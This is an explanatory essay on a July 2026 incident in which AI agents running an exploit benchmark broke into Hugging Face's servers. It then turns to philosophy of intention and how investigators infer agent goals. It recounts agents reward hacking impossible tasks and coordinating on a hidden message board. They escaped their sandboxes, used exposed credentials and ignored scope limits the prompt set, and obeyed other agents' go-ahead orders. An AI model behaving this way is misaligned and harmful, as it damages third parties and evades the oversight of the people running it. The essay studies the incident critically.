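# Developer intent and agent goals in accounts of harm by autonomous systems

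## What happened in July 2026, and whose intent is in question?

Developer intent is what the people who built, trained or tested an AI system were trying to bring about. It can differ from the goal that the system's behaviour serves, and the difference matters most when a system does harm that nobody ordered. One of the best-documented cases dates from July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could exploit flaws in software. During the test, the models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was trying to measure the models' abilities, but the break-in served the goal of getting a passing score.

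The intruders were AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a task in steps, running a command, reading the result and picking the next command. (Lawyers use "agent" differently, for someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal.) The developer builds and trains the model, the deployer puts it to work in some setting, and the user gives it a task. In July 2026 OpenAI filled all three roles, since it had trained the models, ran them on its own machines and set their tasks. An outside group maintained the test. That group had no part in running the test, according to a Hugging Face timeline that the security writer Schneier (2026) quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

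### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 computer security tasks. Each gives an agent a piece of software with a weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a short string of data, the "flag", as proof of success. OpenAI explained in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it runs such tests to find out what a model is capable of and which safeguards it needs before release. To see the upper limit of that ability, it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous security work in its public products.

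To keep the work safe, OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that restrict what code can run and what it can reach. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI also intended each agent to work alone.

Two models took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration with other agents, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

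OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a score that developers assign to results, and it is always an imperfect measure of what they want. Forlini (2026) explained in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that reward hacking occurs when a model finds a way to get the reward that its trainers never intended. In an old example from OpenAI's research, an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets and never finished the course.

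ExploitGym made this kind of behaviour more likely because some of its tasks may have no honest solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

The main source for what the agents were told is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that each agent had been instructed to use only one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

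### The break-in and its discovery

The behaviour behind the break-in began two months earlier, in training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, although it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a workaround. It tried to reach the internet through the package service, a tool for installing software, but failed and left a file there. Four days later another agent that was missing a file it needed wrote a note in the same service asking for a copy. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board.

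By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the package service, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed some message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the volume of agent activity knocked the service offline. Security staff closed the holes they had found and rebuilt the service, which erased the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

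The board was back within about a day. On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the rebuilt service, and within hours more than 50 agents were posting there. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed.

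Early on, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. Some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag, so most of the effort on the board went into making a cheat look legitimate. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

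Agents turned to Hugging Face because it might host material about the test. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already exposed on the public internet, and shared them on the board. The next day agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 agents took part. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they had opened was five datasets with apparent links to ExploitGym and a sister test.

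A few agents declined to take part, including one that wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Ethical concerns seldom changed what agents did, though, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous AI agent system of unknown origin. Hugging Face also notified law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

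Meanwhile the agents had returned to OpenAI's research infrastructure and gained administrator access to a cluster of machines, which set off an alert on 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlighted the part of an August talk by OpenAI staff that described how the agents were linked to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them.

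In its first post, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) admitted its part and said that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken in to obtain test solutions. Hugging Face gave the same motive in a detailed timeline published about a week later. On 5 August, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference about the message boards and how they began in May. OpenAI and METR each published a report on 26 August. These were the fullest accounts, and they changed the public understanding of the events in two ways.

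The account of the attack changed in both scale and motive. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) pointed out that earlier coverage had described one or two agents. METR concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. It inferred this from their messages, their actions and their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. On the same day, OpenAI still named looking up solutions online as a primary driver, though it also reported that most of the agents already had the right flag. METR's explanation fits that detail better, since an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it.

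### Four facts that an account can mix up

Anyone who explains this incident has four separate facts to establish, and none of them can be read off from another.

| Fact | In the July 2026 incident | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer wanted | A measurement of how well its models exploit software, taken inside isolated sandboxes | Test plans, training aims, what staff wrote at the time |
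| What the developer knew or could have foreseen | Some staff had seen agents use a message board and reach the internet; no published evidence shows that anyone expected an attack on Hugging Face | Alerts, internal messages, records of who read them and what they decided |
| What instruction the system received | Exploit the assigned target through one specified weakness | The prompt, and any later messages the agents treated as orders |
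| What outcome the system's behaviour served | A passing score; at Hugging Face, mainly information about the scorer | Action logs, messages, chain of thought |

OpenAI wrote that the models' actions "were unintended" and were a byproduct of their attempts at the test. A company in this position would write that whether or not it was true, but the circumstances support it, since it is hard to name anything OpenAI stood to gain. The cheating spoiled the measurement the test was meant to produce. The agents also attacked OpenAI itself and were able to read 956 of its stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

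OpenAI wanted persistence and teamwork from the research model, and it wanted to see skilled hacking in the test. A developer can want all of these traits without wanting the event they combined to produce.

What OpenAI knew is harder to establish, because different people knew different things. The team that saw the message board in late May was not the group that handled the outage in July, and the leaders of the July response did not understand the board's significance. The on-call staff of 27 June knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to move through the network, and they let the run continue. Why this knowledge was never combined is a question for accident analysis. "OpenAI knew" is too imprecise for an account of intent, which needs to state who knew what and on which day.

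Some things that nobody knew at the time could have been discovered. OpenAI already had software that monitors chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running that software on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The ExploitGym paper had also warned that some tasks might be impossible. And on 13 May, two months before the attack, an agent in training had used an exposed Hugging Face credential to hunt for a missing file. OpenAI described that episode in August, when it reconstructed the events.

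OpenAI found in retrospect that its training had rewarded some of the behaviour that later did the damage. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. The developers had not chosen to teach this behaviour. They had written a reward for a result, and the training process gave that reward however the agent achieved the result. A reward is therefore good evidence of what a developer might have discovered by looking, but not of what the developer wanted.

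OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which concedes only that the warning was there. In the blog post summarising the report, published the same day, it wrote "should have triggered", which comes close to admitting fault.

OpenAI left the exact prompt given to the agents out of its report, as Forlini noted, so METR's description of it is the best public substitute. The agents' reasoning supports that description. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

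Agents took instructions from one another as well as from the prompt, exchanging assignments, deadlines and permissions on the message board. OpenAI described an agent that held back from running unauthorised code at Hugging Face because its task did not cover that. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. The message was in a sense an order to attack, written by an agent rather than a human.

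The fourth fact concerns only the agents' behaviour. Researchers call behaviour goal-directed to the degree that it is organised around an outcome and adapts when the route to that outcome changes. A system can behave this way whether or not it has a mind. The July agents clearly did so in repeatedly seeking a pass from the scorer. When OpenAI erased the message board, they built another, and when one route to the internet closed, they found a second.

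Speaking of "the agents' goal" is a simplification to the extent that some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own result, because the findings might help the others. The behaviour also rested on a mistake about the scorer, so none of the work at Hugging Face could have raised anyone's score, but an outcome can organise what a system does even if the system gets no closer to it.

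Outsiders have checked some of these facts more thoroughly than others. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI handled its own investigation. The instruction and the outcome therefore have independent support, although OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public details. The public depends largely on OpenAI to learn what the company wanted and knew. That may change. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states have asked it to preserve documents, Axios reported.

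### Two opposite errors

Both common mistakes about the incident take one of these facts and let it stand in for the rest.

The more accusing mistake is to attribute the agents' goal to the company, reasoning that because OpenAI made the agents that hacked Hugging Face, it must have built them to hack. The inference is natural, because until recently a purposeful break-in always had a person behind it. Hugging Face made a similar inference in good faith on 16 July, before anyone knew the source. It wrote of "the attacker's agents" and wondered whether this attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely available one with none, but the agents were not carrying out any person's plan.

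The same inference persisted after OpenAI admitted it was the source. On the day of the admission, Mogull (2026), in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, explained the attack as a model achieving "its defined objective". This is partly right, since the aim of passing the test did come from the test. But the title conflates the score with the instruction. According to METR's later findings, OpenAI had asked for one weakness in one target, and the agents spent days on methods that they had been told would fail. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a critic's blunter view that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action". On that view, the prompt should have called for the attack on Hugging Face, but by METR's account it directed the agents away from it.

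OpenAI trained for persistence, rewarded some cheating, turned off its filters and gave the agents enormous amounts of computing time. A defender of the accusation could cite these facts, but they bear on what OpenAI should have foreseen and whether it took enough care, and do not show that anyone wanted the break-in. Mistakenly accusing OpenAI of intent also tends to help the company, because it can answer by showing that it did not mean to do it, and the discussion ends before reaching the alert of 27 June. Schneier avoided this mistake when he asked why nobody was charging OpenAI and compared the case to the Morris worm, which he called another experiment that escaped the lab. Whatever a court would make of his question, it does not depend on OpenAI having secretly ordered an attack.

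The other mistake is to use the agents' autonomy to leave the company out of the story, usually by saying "it went rogue". Headlines used the phrase within days, including Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* and NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Both attribute the idea to OpenAI, but its post of 21 July does not contain the word "rogue". In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, media researcher Johannes Klingebiel objected to the framing because he thought the companies were in effect saying "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model".

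That criticism is fair when applied to the headlines, but about half right when applied to OpenAI. The post makes the models the subject of nearly every verb in its account of the attack, but it also states that OpenAI had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off, which is an odd thing to volunteer if the aim is to blame everything on the model. The post doesn't mention the warnings in May and June, and a reader who had only been told "it went rogue" would not think to ask about them. The later phrase in OpenAI's August post, "dangerous actions that no human directed", has the same limitation, because it is accurate about the lack of human instruction but leaves out what the humans knew.

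Some who rejected the word "rogue" overcorrected. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI’s model didn’t go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face*, the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley attributed the failure to the people who designed the test, relaxed the controls and underestimated the model. This rightly holds the company responsible. But the rest of the article describes the models as simply pursuing the task OpenAI gave them, and omits the limits that were part of that task. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, accepted nearly all of the article's facts but found its framing "deeply misleading". He granted that the models had not swapped their objective for a new one and were still trying to maximise a test score, but he did not find this reassuring.

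Buckley and Haggstrom disagree more about the meaning of "rogue" than about what happened. The word can mean that a system has adopted its own agenda, which these agents mostly had not, or that it is acting outside anyone's control, which they did for days. Calling the agents rogue therefore tells the reader very little unless the writer specifies which meaning is intended.

Platformer avoided both mistakes by saying that AI companies can be responsible for what their models do even when those models are partly outside their control. Willison made nearly the same point when he called the incident an "accidental attack". The phrase is accurate because the agents carried out an attack that OpenAI did not want, but it leaves open how much of it OpenAI should have foreseen.

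## What does it mean to intend an outcome?

OpenAI called its agents' actions "unintended", which fits the evidence about the company's aims. But the agents spent days planning, dividing up the work and arguing over who should do what, so it is natural to say they intended the break-in. Whether that is literally true or only a convenient way of talking depends on what an intention is.

In everyday use, people intend to do things in the future, act now with some further intention, and do things intentionally rather than by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats the link between these uses as the main puzzle. Some theories start from a state of mind and use it to explain action, while others start from the action and explain how its parts are connected. An investigator using the first kind of theory on an AI system would examine what happens inside the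 model, while one using the second would examine what the model did and in what order.

### Anscombe's question

In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which the answer gives the agent's own reason for acting. Speaks (2009), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, separates this sense from two others. If someone asks why the lights went out, the answer is a cause, such as a blown fuse. If someone asks why you think the cafeteria has french fries today, the answer is evidence, such as a sign. But if someone asks why a man suddenly left a lecture, the answer "He needed more coffee" gives his reason for leaving.

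People can also refuse the question, as when someone answers "I did not know I was doing that" or when their leg jerked because a doctor tapped their knee. Someone who answers "for no particular reason" has accepted the question but has little to say in reply.

Whether a person can refuse the question "Why are you doing that?" depends on how the action is described. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* gives an example from Anscombe's book, in which a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank. His single action is intentional as sawing a plank but unintentional as sawing Smith's plank.

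Anscombe's best-known case is a man pumping water into the tank of a house after someone has poisoned the source. He is moving his arm, working the pump, refilling the tank and poisoning the household, all at once. If he belongs to the plot and is asked why he is doing these things, he can answer that he moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. If he instead knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job, he has given no reason for poisoning anyone, so by Anscombe's definition he does not poison them intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, counts him as poisoning the household intentionally even though he does not *intend* their deaths. The difference matters outside philosophy because calling the poisoning "unintentional" sounds like excusing him, which he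 hardly deserves.

Anscombe also compared a shopper's list with the list of a detective who follows the shopper and writes down each purchase. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list, whereas the shopper has to change what is in the basket. An intention works like the shopper's list. The fact that OpenAI's planned measurement resulted in a burglary is therefore not evidence that OpenAI had planned a burglary.

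### Davidson's causes and Bratman's plans

The philosopher Donald Davidson opened his essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) by asking how a reason explains an action "by giving the agent's reason for doing what he did" (quoted in Hieronymi 2011, *Reasons for Action*). He answered that the reason combines a desire with a belief. For example, I want the room lit and believe that flipping the switch will light it, and together these cause me to flip the switch. If the light also warns a burglar that I am at home, I have warned him unintentionally, because I had no desire to.

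Davidson insisted that reasons cause actions because a person can have a reason for doing something, do it, and still have done it for some other reason. On his view, the person acted for the reason that produced the action. He later conceded that the reason must also cause the action in the right way, using the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope. Wanting this unnerves the climber so much that he loses his grip. His desire caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. OpenAI likewise wanted to see skilled hacking, and that wish helped cause some, but the hacking reached Hugging Face's servers through events that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

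Davidson first thought he could explain intention entirely through reasons for present actions. He gave this up because people can intend to do things they have not begun, such as reviewing a book they have yet to open.

Michael Bratman (1987) built his theory around these intentions for the future, which he treated as parts of unfinished plans. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) writes that plans "pose problems of means, filter solutions to those problems, and guide action". Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday evening has to work out how to reach the airport. If she is also meeting a friend that afternoon, she must rule out the afternoon shuttle. When the time comes she sets off, and if no taxi appears she looks for a bus. Merely wishing to be home would not require any of this. According to the summary of Bratman's view in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time,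 and Self-Governance*, a planner also needs a special reason to give up a plan.

### Means and side effects

These roles help distinguish an intended means from a foreseen side effect, a result that someone expects but seeks neither as an end nor as a means. Bratman compared two bomber pilots. The first bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill children in the school next door. The second bombs the school itself because he wants the deaths to terrify the enemy into surrender. Both pilots know that the same number of children may die. But if the children moved away the night before, the second pilot would have to find them or change his plan, while the first would carry on, probably with relief.

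The doctrine of double effect gives moral weight to the difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. Chappell, in *What Have I Done?*, quotes the traditional conditions under which a person may knowingly cause harm. The act must be good or at least indifferent in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the harm must not be the means to that effect, and there must be a serious enough reason for permitting the harm. People who invoke the doctrine in their own defence tend to forget the last condition, but an unintended harm can still fail the doctrine's test if the reason for allowing it was too weak.

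The usual objection is that a clever enough description can turn any means into a side effect. Philippa Foot (1967) imagined explorers trapped in a cave with rising water because a fat companion is stuck in the only exit. If they blew him up with dynamite, they could claim that they intended only to blow him into small pieces and that his death was a side effect. Foot thought this claim ridiculous, but it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with it, because his death itself does not clear the exit.

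The July agents could use the same trick. On 10 July some of them asked for access to private datasets on Hugging Face, and a few received it, according to METR. They needed the information, but they did not need the access to be unauthorised. So running commands on the servers was their means, and doing so *without permission* was arguably a side effect. A burglar could make the same argument, since he would also accept the silver if the owner gave it to him.

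Warren Quinn (1989) proposed revising the doctrine of double effect so that its stricter standard applies when someone deliberately involves a victim in a way that serves his purpose, knowing that this will harm the victim. The burglar and the cave explorers both meet that condition. However, the revised doctrine no longer depends on whether the person intended the harm itself. Anscombe would have objected earlier, to the narrow description of what the explorers intend, because she denied that a private act of intending determines what someone is doing. In her view, the explorers cannot make their act something other than killing by thinking only about clearing the exit.

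### The July case, asked twice

Asking why someone is doing something assumes that they mean to do it. In an example from Frey (2023), Smith asks Jones why he is waking up poor Fido, which takes for granted that Jones means to wake the dog. "Why did OpenAI attack Hugging Face?" likewise assumes that OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI can refuse that question without being evasive, but it cannot refuse every question.

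| Who | Description of what they did | Does "Why?" apply? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing how well its models exploit software | Yes: to learn what they can do before release |
| OpenAI | Switching off the filters on dangerous security work | Yes: to see the upper limit of their ability |
| OpenAI | Letting the run of 27 June continue | Yes, for the on-call staff, who knew what the agents were doing and advised that it need not stop |
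| OpenAI | Sending agents into Hugging Face's servers | No: no published evidence shows that anyone knew |
| An agent | Running commands on Hugging Face's servers | Yes: to find out how the scorer worked |
| An agent | Going outside its assigned task | Yes, if its reasoning noted the limit: it thought the task impossible within it |
| An agent | Trying to fool a check that did not exist | No: it believed that the check was real |

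A company has no single mind to question, so the answers for OpenAI depend on which employee gives them. Anscombe discussed someone who directs a project without seeing it and knows what is happening only because he gave the orders. She asked what becomes of this knowledge when nobody carries out the orders. OpenAI's staff were in that position from 8 July. They could have said without checking that they were running a security test, but that no longer adequately described what hundreds of the agents were doing.

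The agents' answers form a chain like the plotter's at the pump. An agent calling itself JAN183411 was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. It did this to get further into the company's systems, where it wrote that it "could retrieve prior agents' hidden logs for exact task", and those logs might help it pass. METR had an AI model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. It also tagged 44 as exploring opportunistically, so some chains were short or vague. METR did not have time to check the sorting closely.

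As a further check on claims of this kind, Anscombe held that someone who does one thing in order to achieve another must accept "but that won't achieve it" as an objection. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software it was supposed to attack, and assigned other agents to find out. They found no connection, and the coordinating agent seemed to lose interest. But its record stops soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of computing budget.

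A few weeks after the attack, Fortune (2026) wrote that "The AI didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". This is close to the pumping man's excuse, and METR's later evidence undermines it, since agents had written that Hugging Face was outside what the user authorised. Even if the agents had not cared about authorisation, the excuse would not fit, because their plan depended on the hacking, whereas the pumping man's wages did not depend on the poison. The same article quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things", which can also be true. An agent can intend to run commands on someone's server without intending to damage it, and one agent avoided deleting or rebooting machines while it continued to use stolen credentials.

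Descriptions also resolve an apparent contradiction in what OpenAI published on 26 August. Its blog post called the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", while its technical report said the agents acted "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks". Both are right if the agents were trying to pass tasks that were meant to produce a measurement.

### Two other developers

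Suppose a different developer wants Hugging Face's private data. It trains agents to break in, then gives them a security test with impossible tasks so that they will go looking. The agents' logs might be identical to the July logs, including the prompt telling them to stick to one weakness. Yet this developer intends the break-in as a means of getting the data, and if the agents had stalled, it would have adjusted the training until they proceeded. Evidence of such adjustments would be in the developer's records, not in the agents' messages.

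Suppose a developer wants only the measurement but starts the test even though earlier runs have made her nearly certain that the agents will break into some outside company. She will be pleased if they stay in the sandbox, so by Bratman's test she does not intend the break-in. Anscombe would treat the claim "I was only running my test" as she treated the similar claim by the man at the pump. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, thought it best to count every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable as intended. By his standard, this developer intends the break-in, as does the one who wanted the data. Anscombe later attacked that view for erasing the important difference between intending a consequence and only foreseeing it.

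Keeping the distinction does not excuse the second developer. Double effect requires a serious reason for permitting the harm, and she could have waited for a better sandbox. Criminal law has a separate category, knowledge, for people in her position. OpenAI's position, according to the published record, differs from hers. Some of its staff knew in June that agents were moving through the network, which made some kind of trouble foreseeable, but it is a much stronger claim that they were nearly certain of an attack on another company.

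### Can an AI agent intend anything?

Anscombe thought that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, although it cannot express one. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) similarly defines intentionality in AI systems as a pattern of behaviour with marks such as purpose, foresight and persistence, without attributing consciousness or personhood to them. Bratman's roles set a more demanding standard than the cat's stalking does, and METR's evidence is detailed enough to apply that standard.

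The agents treated their aim as something they had to work out how to achieve. When Hugging Face rejected their requests as bot traffic, they looked for workarounds, and they used a third party's hacked machine as a staging ground. Coordinator agents divided large aims into assignments, which other agents divided further, much as a person fills in the details of a rough plan.

The agents also ruled out options that conflicted with their earlier decisions. One team had agreed that only a single agent should write to a shared file store. When the file disappeared and its owner stopped responding, a teammate with a spare copy hesitated, asking itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It checked what the team had done before, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy only when nobody objected. Another agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for data, but dropped the idea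 when a teammate vetoed it as social engineering. These rules often failed, and one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

The limits in OpenAI's prompt did not constrain planning in this way. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued. It understood the limit but did not plan within it. A system can reason about an instruction without making it part of its plan, which is one reason a prompt is poor evidence of what the system will try to do.

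The evidence that the agents stuck to their plans is mixed. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects within hours when the attack on Hugging Face began to work. But one agent had promised to give up its own chance of passing for the sake of an experiment. It was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, then reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go" and decided to keep the promise. METR could not confirm that it did so. METR also warned that the AI model it used to read the transcripts may have made the agents look more coordinated than they were. Even so, the behaviour fits the roles Bratman gives to intention well enough that denying the agents had intentions requires some further condition.

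Daniel Dennett thought no further condition was needed. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he described three ways to predict what a thing will do: from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If treating it as an agent reliably predicts a wide range of behaviour that the other methods cannot handle, then it has beliefs and desires in the only sense Dennett thought mattered. A defender at Hugging Face could have guessed a good deal about the intruders by assuming they wanted anything connected with ExploitGym, but nothing by looking at the billions of numbers inside the model. Critics reply that this is too loose a test, since it implies that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a trivial case and held that it differs from a person in degree.

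In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, because a language model has learned to continue text. In their view, the character's wishes are no more the model's own than Macbeth's are the actor's. Some of the July messages fit this account. Agents wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding the message board and asked one another to accept "permadeath", which reads like a film about hackers. But an actor who robs a real bank in character has still committed robbery, and Shanahan and his colleagues warned that a role-playing system with access to tools can do real harm. Their account also fits July's agents less closely than the chatbots of 2023, because OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded results, whether or not the text made a convincing character.

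In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle argued that only a being capable of conscious thought has real intentions, and that everything else merely behaves *as if* it had them, as water running downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the sea. On this view, METR's findings are irrelevant to whether an AI system has real intentions, because they concern behaviour and reasoning text. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in AI systems, so someone who accepts Searle's view has to leave that question open or answer it on general grounds.

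Others require a grasp of norms. Robert Brandom argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that to intend something is to take on a commitment that others can hold one to, so a parrot that squawks "I promise" has made no commitment. The agents showed more sign of grasping norms than the parrot does. They apologised for false alarms, reproached each other over broken agreements and asked whether the attack was ethical. Their ethical doubts rarely changed what they did, and a sceptic will take this as evidence that they were reproducing the language of obligation. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people also do things they have just called wrong without anyone concluding that they lack intentions.

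Searle and Dennett could read the same transcripts and still disagree about whether the agents intended the break-in. The transcripts do support the functional claim that the agents planned the break-in as a means to passing. A writer can reasonably say "the agents intended it" in that sense, as long as readers do not take it as a claim about conscious experience.

### Why intention does not settle responsibility

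Even if the agents had intentions in the fullest sense, that would not make them responsible. A four-year-old can intend to hit her brother, and a dog can intend to steal the roast, but it would be wrong to put either on trial. Most philosophers think that responsibility also requires some ability to understand moral reasons and act on them, though they disagree about how much.

The agents' intention would not relieve OpenAI of responsibility either. Two parties can intend the same thing, as a burglar and the man who hired him do. If only one of them intends it, the other may still be at fault. A father who leaves a loaded gun within reach of his young son cannot defend himself by saying that the boy meant to pull the trigger, because he should have guarded against exactly that. Chiappetta and Mahari argue that a system that cannot bear legal duties does not take over responsibility from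 its makers, but that in practice responsibility can be spread so thinly among developers, deployers and users that no one meets the legal test for fault.

*God and the Good Life* notes that to hold someone responsible under a description, we need to ask whether they knew, or should have known, that the description was true of what they were doing. For OpenAI, the most important description is probably "running agents that are already using a package service to move through our network". Some of its staff knew by 27 June that this description was true.

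## How can investigators tell whether a system was pursuing a goal?

Investigators have to infer an AI agent's goal because it isn't written in the model's code. For the July attack, they had the agents' actions, their written reasoning and some of their training records. The strongest method is to rerun the same agents with one condition changed, but the investigators mostly couldn't do this.

### Behaviour that adapts

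The simplest sign of a goal is what a system does when something blocks its usual route. A hungry dog will go around a wall that would stop a rolling ball. When the July agents rebuilt their erased message board, they put their messages in folder names instead of files. Finding a new way to get the same result is better evidence of a goal than repeating the old way. Some of this behavior may still have been habit, since OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board existed. A message board can also serve many purposes, so investigators cannot tell from the rebuilding which one the agents had.

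*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of evidence into a test. It defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it would not change shape if the pipe were wider, so it fails the test.

"Discovering Agents" uses the example of a mouse on ice, standing between two squares. Whichever way the mouse sets off, it slips the other way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. Heading right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and heading left gets it 30% of the time. The odds are then changed so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of the change. If it switches direction, it was going right because of the cheese, but if it keeps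 going right, it had some other reason or none.

A thermostat fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat passes only if we count them as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by reinforcement learning likewise pass only if we include the training process, because they stop adapting when training ends. On that reading, the goal-directed system in July was OpenAI's training process, not the agents it produced.

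The July agents could adapt without retraining by reading what other agents posted. On 9 July one agent volunteered to crash its own machine, hoping the software it was attacking would restart in an easier version. It never reported back. Other agents posted warnings that the damage was permanent, and METR found that agents became much more cautious about forcing restarts. They changed their behavior after learning that an action had a different effect from the one they expected.

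To test whether a system is pursuing a goal, an investigator has to change what the system believes about its situation, which is harder than changing the situation itself. Moving the cheese tests a mouse's goal only if the mouse knows the cheese has moved, and the same is true of AI agents. In July, the agents worked for days to fool a check that did not exist. An observer who knew only how the real scorer worked would have concluded that this effort served no purpose.

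### Separating a goal from its side effects

A system that adapts may still cause many outcomes that it was not trying to cause. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed distinguishing these from intended outcomes by considering whether the agent would still have a reason to act if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

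*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea but objects that the earlier definition lets an agent intend outcomes it does not believe it can influence. Under the paper's first definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it also guaranteed to bring about that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he could get the money without a fire, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

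Investigators can apply the definition to the July break-in by asking two questions. Would the agents have stayed off Hugging Face's servers if someone had given them a full description of the scorer at the start? If so, they broke in to learn about the scorer. Would they have stayed away if Hugging Face's staff were going to spend days cleaning up the company's systems anyway? That would have given the agents no reason to stay away, so the staff's trouble was a side effect.

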